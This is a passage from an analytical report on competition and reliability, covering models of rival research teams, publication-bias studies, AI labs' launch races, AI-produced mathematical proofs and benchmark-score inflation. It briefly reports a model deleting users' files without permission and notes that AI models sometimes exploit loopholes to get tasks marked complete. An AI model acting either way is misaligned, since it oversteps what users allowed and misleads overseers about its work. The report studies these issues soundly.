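If 200 of 1,000 ideas are true and 800 are false, the ratio of true to false ideas, R, is 0.25. If one team tests each idea with a false positive rate (α) of 0.05 and a false negative rate (β) of 0.2, it confirms 160 of the true ideas and 40 of the false ones, so 80 percent of the positive findings are right.

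If ten teams test each idea, at least one will almost certainly detect each true idea, which adds 40 correct findings. But each false idea also gets ten chances to pass a test that it passes one time in twenty, so about 40 percent pass at least once. That produces 321 false findings and 200 true ones, so only 38 percent of the findings are correct.

The table shows how the share changes with the number of teams. Its last column uses a lower power (the chance that a study detects a real effect) of 24 percent, the average Smaldino and McElreath found for small effects in 44 reviews of the social and behavioural sciences.

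| Teams testing each idea | Share of findings that are right, 80% power | Share of findings that are right, 24% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 55% |
| 2 | 71% | 52% |
| 5 | 52% | 45% |
| 10 | 38% | 37% |

Having more teams work on the same question does the most damage to reliability when the individual studies are good. When the studies are weak, a single team already gets nearly half of its positive findings wrong, and adding a second team makes little difference.

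The damage also depends on what the other teams publish. If all ten teams had 80 percent power and published every positive result, they would produce about 1,600 correct papers and 400 false ones, so 80 percent of the papers would be right, just as with one team. Readers could also tell true ideas from false ones, because a true idea would typically have eight papers supporting it and a false one none or one. The share falls to 38 percent only if a single positive result is taken as conclusive and the other teams' results go unpublished.

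The priority rule encourages this by giving latecomers little credit, though most scooped teams in structural biology published anyway. Journals' preference for positive results does the same and needs no rivalry at all. (Some journals now accept studies before anyone knows the results.)

A finding is much more likely to be true if more than one team has reported it. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) made this point in reply to Ioannidis in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. In the example with ten teams and 80 percent power, the chance that an idea is true rises from 38 to 74 percent if at least two teams find the effect, and to 96 percent if at least three do. The paper also cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied three or more times had held up consistently.

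Ioannidis thought that findings would be less reliable in a "hot" field. Because "timing is of the essence in beating competition", each team rushes to publish its most impressive positive result. Once one has appeared in a prestigious journal, a negative result becomes worth publishing as a refutation, so extreme claims and extreme refutations follow each other quickly. He noted that this sequence was very common in molecular genetics. But he allowed that a hot field may attract larger studies and stricter standards, which would make its findings more reliable.

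Bias in a single team can make findings as unreliable as competition among many teams does. Ioannidis gives a separate formula for bias, in which researchers report a positive result from some of the analyses that should have come out negative. In the example with one team and 80 percent power, reporting 30 percent of those analyses as positive lowers the share of correct findings to 39 percent, nearly the same as with ten unbiased teams. A field's failure rate is therefore not enough to tell whether bias or competition caused the failures.

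Ioannidis's broader claim, that most published findings are false, is disputed. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis* (Goodman and Greenland, 2007) called his proof partly circular, because his model lets even strong studies provide only modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his estimates of the probability that a finding is true ranged from 0.1 to 85 percent, depending on the type of study. The effect of adding teams does not depend on who is right.

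### Careless methods that spread without a race

Pressure to publish many papers can do similar damage. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, new laboratories copy the methods of those that publish most. The simulation has 100 laboratories testing new hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory puts a certain effort, e, into its methods, on a scale from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer studies, because a laboratory starts one at each step with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). But more effort also means fewer false positives. If W is the laboratory's power, its false-positive rate is

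α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Journals accept every positive new finding and no negative ones, and the oldest laboratories tend to close.

The laboratories start with an effort of 75 and a power of 0.8, which gives a false-positive rate of 5 percent. One in eight of their studies has a positive result, and 64 percent of those results are right. A laboratory that cuts its effort to 1 has a false-positive rate of 67 percent. It publishes almost nine times as many papers, but only 12 percent of them are right. Working faster multiplies its output by only 1.6, and the rest of the increase comes from the higher false-positive rate.

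When Smaldino and McElreath held statistical power fixed in their model and let laboratories' effort evolve, effort fell and false findings became more common. Effort still fell to its minimum when half of all studies were replications and the penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the payoff the original laboratory had received for the finding. Some careless laboratories always escaped detection, and those had the most successors.

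*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports that an independent programmer rebuilt the model from its published description and got the same main result. The rebuild also exposed a coding error in the original. With the error fixed, the simulated laboratories at first turned almost entirely to replications, which were easy to publish, before careless new research took over again.

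These laboratories are not in a priority race, because none can scoop another. Matt Clancy, in *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?*, points out that speed still matters, because a laboratory may close before it has built up a record. But scoop protection would not help these laboratories. They would need employers and funders to stop judging them by the number of papers they publish.

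Smaldino and McElreath's evidence from real research only partly fits the model. Average statistical power showed no sign of rising between 1960 and 2011 despite repeated calls for larger samples, which is what one would expect if careers reward small studies. But power did not fall either, so these figures do not show methods getting steadily worse. *Reproducibility of science* (Eisner, 2018) quotes another model, in which researchers who want the best careers should run small studies with 10 to 40 percent power. Half of the studies they publish then reach wrong conclusions, again without a race for priority.

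### What publication records show

Scientists often say that competition harms their work. Anderson and three co-authors used focus groups to study this in *The perverse effects of competition on scientists' work and relationships* (2007). Fanelli (2010), in *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?*, reports that scientists in such groups have described the need to compete as a threat to integrity. Focus groups can reveal how competition does harm, but they record what scientists believe and cannot show how many papers are wrong as a result. Scientists may also have in mind competition for grants and jobs, which occurs even between people working on different questions.

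Fanelli looked for signs of pressure to publish in a random sample of 1,316 papers from 2000 to 2007 that tested a hypothesis and had a corresponding author in the United States. Papers were more likely to support their hypothesis if the corresponding author worked in a state where academics published more papers each. The link remained after he adjusted for research spending and the type of study, but its size is very uncertain. One extra paper per academic was associated with odds of a positive result between 2 and 87 times higher.

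The most productive states may have the best universities, whose scientists choose better hypotheses. Fanelli doubted that this was the whole explanation, because in several states at least 95 percent of papers reported positive results, and almost no scientist is right that often. His finding is reasonable evidence that something filters out negative results, but weaker evidence that pressure to publish is responsible.

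Fanelli's later studies mostly went against the idea that pressure to publish drives misconduct. *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* (Fanelli, Costas and Larivière, 2015) compared 611 retracted papers and 2,226 corrected ones with other papers from the same journals. The most productive authors had fewer retractions, although they should have had more if pressure to publish drove misconduct. They also corrected their papers more often. Retractions were more common in countries that pay scientists cash for publications, but not in countries where publications decide careers or university funding.

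Retractions are rare and depend on somebody investigating, so Fanelli, Costas and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct via Matched-Control Analysis*, used papers that specialists had screened for duplicated images. As before, cash rewards were associated with more duplication, and other incentives to publish were not. One secondary analysis found more duplication among highly productive first authors in richer countries, but the team warned that this could be a chance result because they had run many tests.

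Exaggerated results matter more for the replication crisis than misconduct does. In *Meta-assessment of bias in science*, Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis (2017) compared the studies within each of 3,042 meta-analyses, which combine several studies of the same question, to see which kinds reported larger effects. Small studies reported larger effects, and study size accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in results. No other pattern of bias measured this way accounted for more than 1.2 percent. The most productive senior authors were less likely than others to exaggerate.

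The earliest studies of a question tended to overestimate the effect, as one would expect if teams hurry to be first. But the decline in reported effects over time accounted for only 0.4 percent of the variation and was not significant in the main analysis. It could also arise without any hurry, because striking first results attract further studies and are often due to luck. On the other hand, rivalry may explain some of the 27 percent tied to small studies, if fear of being scooped is one reason scientists run them.

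History also suggests that the recent growth in competition is not the main cause. *Publication bias in the social sciences since 1959* recounts that the statistician Theodore Sterling examined roughly 300 psychology articles in the 1950s and found that more than 97 percent reported significant results. He found much the same thirty years later. Competition for academic posts has since become fiercer, but the share was already too high to rise much.

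### Rivalry's share of the crisis

Fanelli's studies measured how much researchers published and how countries reward publication, but none counted how many teams were working on the same question. They are therefore better evidence about the pressure to publish more that Smaldino and McElreath describe than about races.

A rough calculation gives some idea of how much races could reduce reliability. With 24 percent power and one team per idea, 55 percent of positive findings are right, which is close to the success rates in SCORE even though no team has a rival. Suppose instead that two teams pursue each idea, only one positive result per idea reaches a journal, and fear of the rival makes both teams cut their samples by a third. (Structural biologists facing an almost certain rival planned to spend about a third less time.) Power falls to about 18 percent, and the share of positive findings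 that are right falls to 45 percent.

In this example, rivalry accounts for about a sixth of the false findings. The true share across the social and behavioural sciences is probably lower, because many studies have no close rival and many losing teams still publish. It could be much higher in a crowded field with good individual studies, as the example with ten teams shows. The estimate of a sixth is only a guide to the order of magnitude, because it assumes that one idea in five is true, which nobody can check directly.

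Small samples and unpublished negative results are enough to produce a failure rate of this size, so most of the crisis would probably remain even if no scientist feared being beaten. Tyner and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could now count the teams that were working on each claim and check whether claims with more teams failed to replicate more often.

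## AI labs' races to launch models and to solve open problems

The rivals in AI are easy to identify, whereas nobody has counted the teams behind most claims in the social sciences. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and they watch one another's launches closely. They also compete to announce that a model has solved a hard mathematical problem, and this competition is more like a scientific priority race than the competition to launch models is.

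### What a company gains by launching first

A theorem can have only one first proof, but a company that launches a model second can still sell it, and can take customers from the first company if its model is better or cheaper. According to Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later at the same price.

Labs still benefit from launching early. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes an investor who called releasing Fable 5.1 before Astra "quite a flex". Investors then expected Anthropic to file for a public sale of shares within weeks. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, cites Ahmed Abbasi of the University of Notre Dame. He said developers were competing for a share of customers' budgets and had to keep showing that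 they were innovating at least as fast as their competitors.

Model launches are therefore priority races only in a weak sense, because the loser keeps most of the reward, as scooped structural biologists keep most of their citations. But the race starts again every few weeks, and a company that is always late will lose customers and investors.

Nobody has measured how much AI companies gain by being first. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model of three companies competing for a commercial prize that favours whoever reaches very advanced AI first. Gan assumes that each company spends half its computing power on making its models stronger, and calculates the incentive it would need to go that fast. Impatience and the fact that each company bears only part of the risk of a catastrophe provide less than a tenth of that incentive, so the prize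 has to provide the rest. Because Gan assumed the speed and solved for the prize, the result is an estimate of how strong rivalry would have to be, and the real incentive could be weaker.

### Evidence that rivals move launch dates

The best evidence comes from December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 the month before, and it topped the industry's rankings. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and delayed advertising and other projects to focus on ChatGPT. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025). Sun (2025), citing The Verge, reported that OpenAI had brought the launch of GPT-5.2 forward from later in December to the 9th. It came out on the 11th. Some employees apparently wanted to delay the release to develop the model further, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2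 to Market After 'Code Red'*.

OpenAI disputed part of this. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, said the code red had helped with the release but was not why the model came out that week. The company also said customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean OpenAI had a working version before the memo.

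Both accounts could be largely true. If OpenAI had planned to launch by the end of December, rivalry brought the date forward by at most 20 days. That is short compared with the "many months" the company said it had spent building the model, but it could be a large part of the time left for final tests and writing up the results. A modest change of date could therefore affect the published claims much more than the model.

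Other launches also came close together:

- On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex within minutes of each other, as the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) noted. OpenAI's came second, according to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*.
- On 23 April, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 a week after Anthropic's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).
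- On 9 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became available on the same day, as Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reports.
- In the first week of September, Anthropic launched on Tuesday, Meta and Google on Wednesday, and OpenAI on Thursday.

Some of this could be coincidence. If five companies each launched a notable model every six weeks, on working days chosen at random, two of them would launch on the same day about three times a year. But four particular companies would all launch within three working days only about once in fifty years, so chance is a poor explanation for the September launches.

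The timing of the launches may reflect rivalry or a shared calendar. Latent Space's *Claude Fable/Mythos 5.1* described the days before Astra's launch as a "familiar window to take the narrative". Altman told CNBC that everyone was speeding up, but also that people were back from their summer holidays.

The February launches are weaker evidence of haste than they seem. A company cannot prepare a launch in a few minutes, so both models must have been ready, and neither company can have lost much testing time by choosing that morning.

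Companies also delay launches when they have strong reasons to. The Verge's report on GPT-5.2, as reposted by techyes, says that OpenAI's dates often shift because of development problems and server capacity as well as rivals' announcements. Astra was late, and OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, according to The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs*. Last Week in AI reports that in August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for success, after a security incident. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that Meta launched the model that week but held back its most powerful setting for more safety tests.

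### How a launch differs from a scientific paper

The effect of racing is harder to isolate in AI than in science because an AI company sells the model it describes, and its claims may also affect its share price. These motives would lead a company to overstate its product's merits even without a rival. A structural biologist gains credit from a published structure but does not sell it. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched its next update in November, during a price war and ahead of its public sale of shares.

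No referee reads a launch announcement before a lab publishes it. The closest equivalent so far has been the US government's involvement in the release of GPT-5.6. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that OpenAI first limited the model to trusted partners at the government's request, then launched it publicly about two weeks later. But the government was concerned about cyberattacks and had no particular reason to check the company's advertised test scores.

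The companies also keep their methods secret. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, its vice president of research declined to tell reporters exactly how the company had improved the model. Outsiders can use such a model, but they cannot inspect its training data or rebuild it from a published recipe, the way rival laboratories reproduced the 1987 superconductor.

Most independent testing starts after the launch. Willison could not try Astra on the day it came out, when only a limited set of organisations had access and most of the available scores were OpenAI's own. In July, several GPT-5.6 users reported that the model had deleted files without permission. An OpenAI employee replied that such incidents were very rare and came from unsafe configurations.

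Millions of users can find a new model's faults in days, whereas structural biologists took years to improve on a rushed structure. But customers who choose a model in its first week have to rely on the company's claims. A newer model may also come out before anyone has finished testing the old one. GPT-5.2 came out less than a month after GPT-5.1. Once customers have switched, few people have a reason to check the claims about the earlier model.

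### The Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both tested experimental models on its problems.

OpenAI announced on 19 July that its model had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. It had recruited three former medallists to mark the answers. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, after the contest's own markers had graded its model's work. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had waited because the organisers wanted the students to have their celebration first. OpenAI said it had waited until after the closing ceremony, as an organiser had asked.

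OpenAI gained two days of attention by announcing first, but the result seems correct despite the haste. It published the model's proofs, each a few pages long, and its score has stood. Mathematicians can check an Olympiad answer quickly because the problems have known solutions.

Readers could check the proofs more easily than the conditions under which the model produced them. The mathematician Terence Tao warned at the time that results like these depend heavily on how much time and help a contestant gets, and on whether someone submits only the best of many attempts. Even if a proof is correct, readers who don't know these conditions have little idea how reliably the model produces such proofs.

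### The ten Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems.

The model had found older papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Finding the papers was useful, since some were obscure and specialists had missed them. An OpenAI researcher had accurately described an earlier find of this kind as a literature search.

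The solutions were correct, but the capability claim was false. OpenAI could have prevented the mistake in very little time by sending Bloom a message. It is less clear whether a race caused the mistake. OpenAI's rivals were also eager to announce mathematical results, but there is no good public evidence that Weil feared someone else was about to announce this one. Enthusiasm for the company's own product is enough to explain the post.

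Correcting the claim took only about a day because Bloom knew the problems and it was easy to check. The correction was soon out of date. The Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI's models did solve several Erdős problems in 2026.

### The First Proof exercise

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research, designed so that a literature search could not answer them. They had already answered all ten but posted the answers only in encrypted form. They promised to reveal them on 13 February, which gave AI companies about a week to attempt the questions.

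OpenAI submitted attempts at all ten problems and said that six had a high chance of being correct. After reading the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis, it withdrew that assessment for one of the six. The other five still appear to be correct. Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, offered answers to six of the ten. Most of the experts the company consulted judged all six correct, though they disagreed about one.

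Of the twelve proofs that the two companies stood behind, one failed and another was disputed. OpenAI's claim was fairly reliable because the company had said only that its proofs were likely to be right. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also disclosed that the work was a hurried side project and that people had chosen the best of several attempts at some questions.

The mistaken proof is a better example of the second premise than the Erdős post. Its flaw was mathematical, and specialists needed time to find it. OpenAI might have found it too with another few weeks of checking, but by then the organisers would have revealed the answers and the result would have impressed far fewer people.

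### Proofs that a computer can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a post on X that the company's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture. The 87-year-old conjecture says that if a map defined by polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo it. To check a counterexample, a reader can confirm that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place. A computer can do this quickly, so announcing the result without a paper did little harm to its reliability.

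Most theorems need a long argument instead. Mathematicians can write such an argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and what has already been proved.

Working with Claude, Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after several independent checks.

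The second premise, that more time or checking would make a claim more reliable, hardly applies here. Another year of work on the proof would not have made Alpöge's theorem any truer. If a rival had forced him to publish early, the proof would have been less tidy but still correct. A tidier version appeared five days after the original. It had 76,000 lines, making it more than 200 times shorter, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks.

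Papers without computer checks are more exposed to errors. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Within weeks, three papers without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error. This is weak evidence that Lean made the difference, because more than half of the papers had no Lean code, and three retractions with the same cause could easily all fall among them by chance.

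### Whether the computer checked the right statement

A proof checker guarantees that the statement someone typed in has been proved, but that statement may differ from the one announced. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

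Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 comes out as 0. Karazoupis wrote a version of the conjecture that used this kind of subtraction instead of requiring the sum of the primes to equal the even number. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy this version for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. Six separate kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the misworded statement is true. But 3 and 3 gave the wrong sum for all but one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested.

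The risk is small when the statement is short and uses standard definitions. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines of Lean, and Lean's main library already contained the zeta function. Anyone who trusts those few lines does not need to check the other 17 million lines.

The quantum Yang–Mills proof took longer to check. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that a pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a famous prize problem. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts, who had to decide whether its formal definitions described Yang–Mills theory before making it public. On 3 November they were still comparing them with the standard definitions.

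Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that OpenAI's first formal test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. OpenAI had therefore proved what it announced, but readers could not have known that from the original test. A month of checking made the claim more reliable, even though a computer had already verified every line.

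Xena points out that many of OpenAI's other Lean proofs have not yet been examined this way. The Lean kernel also had a bug that could let a false proof through, and AI models sometimes exploit loopholes to get a task marked as complete. These are good reasons to run several independent checkers and read the final statement carefully, as people did for the Riemann hypothesis, but not to distrust proofs that have passed such checks.

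### Credit and understanding

Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work its construction builds on. Proof checkers don't detect missing credit, but it makes capability claims harder to judge, because the strength of the claim "a model proved this theorem" depends on how much of the proof other people had already supplied. The Erdős post was an extreme case, in which other people had supplied the entire proof.

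The committee held back OpenAI's material while checking it, which itself caused a dispute. Its members concluded that a short, fixed delay was worthwhile because the proof could then be released with an account of what it did and did not establish. But they also thought that physicists should agree on such a policy openly, rather than leave it to the group applying it. On 25 November they released everything they had, marking the items they had not assessed, and promised that they would not delay any further releases until physicists had discussed the policy.

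Understanding is harder to measure than credit, and the best evidence on it so far comes from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits each author to five submissions, makes the submissions public under their authors' names, and requires a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

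The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. The increase does not prove that authors understand their papers less, and nobody has published a count of how many can explain their results. If the committee had worried only about errors, it could have required a computer-checked proof with every paper. It asked for videos instead, which suggests that it also sees correct papers that nobody can explain as a problem.

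Such papers make it harder for other researchers to use a theorem's ideas elsewhere or to notice whose ideas they were. The rules may help, but they could also add to the rush. A public list establishes who submitted a result and when, so an author who fears a rival has a reason to submit before working out the explanation.

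## Benchmark scores in launch announcements

An outsider can confirm a benchmark score only by repeating the test under the same conditions, and launch announcements often leave those conditions out. The most important is the harness, meaning the software, tools, prompts and limits on time or tokens (short pieces of text) used in the test. A company can therefore publish an accurate score that still misleads customers about which model is better.

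### The best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings. If one model leads another by 100 points, voters should prefer its answers about 64 percent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of 2 million contests on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It found that the site let a few companies test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March. The paper discloses that most of its authors worked at Cohere, a smaller company whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

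Testing many versions raises the published score even if none is better than the others. Every measured score differs a little from the model's true level because the questions and voters are only a sample. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. A single version has a 2.3 percent chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of 27 versions does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or 46 percent. On average, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions scores 2.0 standard errors above its true level.

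Singh and colleagues report margins of error of about 21 points either way for their own models, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. The table shows how much luck adds with a standard error of that size.

| Equally good versions tested | Average luck of the best one, in standard errors | In Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
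| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Voters are expected to prefer a model with a 22-point lead over another only 53 percent of the time, but on a crowded leaderboard that lead can move it up several places. Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

This kind of luck affects the score less if the site keeps collecting votes on the chosen version, so the inflation is greatest at launch, when the company quotes the score.

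Real versions also differ in quality. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, their scores differed by 38 points. Picking the better version is ordinary product development, and it doesn't harm customers who get the version that earned the score.

Meta announced a score of 1417 on LMArena, which ranked second at the time, for an "experimental chat version" of its Llama 4 Maverick model. Developers could download only a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta's statement was accurate because it disclosed that the high-scoring version was experimental, but a reader who missed the label would have expected a much better product than the one released. Choosing the best score from 27 equally good versions would not explain a fall of 30 places, so the switch of versions mattered far more than the number of versions tested.

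Companies can also train a model to score well on the Arena leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data, with the total amount of training fixed. When they raised the share of Arena conversations from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, so they had far more material for this kind of training than a university laboratory did. The experiment does not establish that either company used the data that way.

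### The same test under different conditions

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI previewed its o3 model and said it had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. No other model had solved more than 2 percent. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, found that the released model solved about 10 percent.

Chance cannot explain a gap of 15 points on a test with at least 180 problems. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, allowed the model more computing power, or tested the model on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the newer set of 290. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize, a non-profit that had tested the December model on its own benchmark, confirmed that the released o3 was a different model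 from the one it had tested.

OpenAI had said in December that the high score came from using a lot of computing power, and its chart included a lower figure close to the one Epoch later measured. The claim was therefore true of the system OpenAI tested, but the model customers got four months later under the same name scored less than half as high.

Smaller changes in test conditions also move scores by several points. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, cites researchers who improved only the harness and raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a coding test by 10.7 percentage points. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores rose significantly after the group upgraded its harness and token limits in February 2026.

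Further examples come from *Life After Llama*, IntuitionLabs' *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, as were Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 39.9% | 58% | Reasoning mode, and who ran the test | *Life After Llama* |
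| Muse Spark 1.3, operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 57.2% | 66.9% | Second-highest or highest reasoning setting | IntuitionLabs |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, questions about documents (OfficeQA Pro) | 57.9% | 67.1% | Documents supplied as images or as text | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, command-line work (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 55.8% | 60.9% | Stricter or looser safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8, office tools (Toolathlon) | 76.2% | 79.9% | Whether runs that produced nothing counted as failures | Anthropic |

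None of the higher scores is wrong. Someone who can supply text instead of images should expect the better result on documents. But customers can be misled if they compare one company's higher figure with another's lower one, or if they cannot use the setting that produced the score.

TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reports that Meta's best scores for Muse Spark 1.3 came from the "max" setting, which Meta held back at launch, so customers could at first use only the next setting down. Meta released the max setting later, after the launch publicity had passed, and customers could then use the setting that had produced the advertised scores.

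### Tables assembled from different runs

All four companies that launched models in the first week of September 2026 published a score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. Anthropic reported 67.4 percent for Fable 5.1. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page lists 75.4 percent for that model. Marie reports 73.7 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 74.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

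The top three scores differ by less than two points, or about two tasks out of 113. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026), which reproduces the official leaderboard from June, shows margins of error of 4 to 6 points for individual models. The differences are therefore too small to rank the top three reliably. Marie points out that someone who read only the scores would conclude that Meta had the best programming model and that Fable 5.1 was far behind.

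Fable 5.1's deficit of eight points is harder to dismiss. Anthropic argues that DeepSWE's hidden tests sometimes reject valid solutions because the test writers had one particular solution in mind. That may be true, but every other model faced the same tests. Differences in harness could also contribute. Anthropic's description of the test gives the number of runs but not the harness, whereas Meta used mini-swe-agent, as the official leaderboard does.

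No company ran all four models. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) explains that Meta tested its own model and copied its rivals' DeepSWE scores from the official leaderboard. For its other comparisons, Meta used its own tests, leaderboards and rivals' published scores, and chose the highest comparable figure it could find. This favours the rivals, which makes the comparison more cautious.

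It is normal for companies to copy rivals' figures into their benchmark tables. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* evaluation document states that scores for other companies' models come from those companies unless otherwise noted. Marie traced several figures in OpenAI's Astra table to Anthropic's announcement two days earlier, including a whole row of four scores in the same order. Copying can be fairer than running a new test, because a company may not know how to get the best results from a competitor's model. But a table of copied scores looks like the results of a single experiment, and readers cannot tell which differences come from the models and which come from how they were tested.

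AutomationBench, the software company Zapier's test of office tasks such as updating sales records and emailing the right team, produced the largest disagreement that week. The table shows the scores that Anthropic and Meta published.

| Model | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | Not listed |
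| Muse Spark 1.3 | Not listed | 49.6% |

Meta reports a score of 49.6 percent for its newest model, Muse Spark, and Anthropic reports 31.4 percent for its newest, Fable 5.1. A customer who compared only these two figures would conclude that Muse Spark was far better, even though Meta's table puts it slightly behind Opus 5 and Anthropic's table puts Opus 5 behind Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's figures come from the official leaderboard. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* page, these scores use a private set of tasks, and a model passes a task only if it meets every requirement. Zapier also publishes 600 other tasks for research. IntuitionLabs says the version in Meta's evaluation had 600 workflows, so Meta may have used the public set.

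A different scoring rule could also produce a gap this large. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, gives partial credit for each objective that a model completes without breaking a rule. Fable 5 scored 48.6 percent this way on Zapier's private tasks, compared with about 17 percent under the strict rule. Meta's figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are close to what leading models scored under that rule in July.

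Even the figures within Anthropic's column are not fully comparable with each other. Anthropic called Fable 5.1's 31.4 percent "a substantial gain" over Fable 5's 17.05 percent. But Fable 5 scored zero on any task that safeguards stopped, while Opus 5 took over the steps that safeguards blocked for Fable 5.1. Zapier reports that Opus 5 helped with 260 of the 657 tasks, and it leaves the combined result out of some rankings because the result is not directly comparable.

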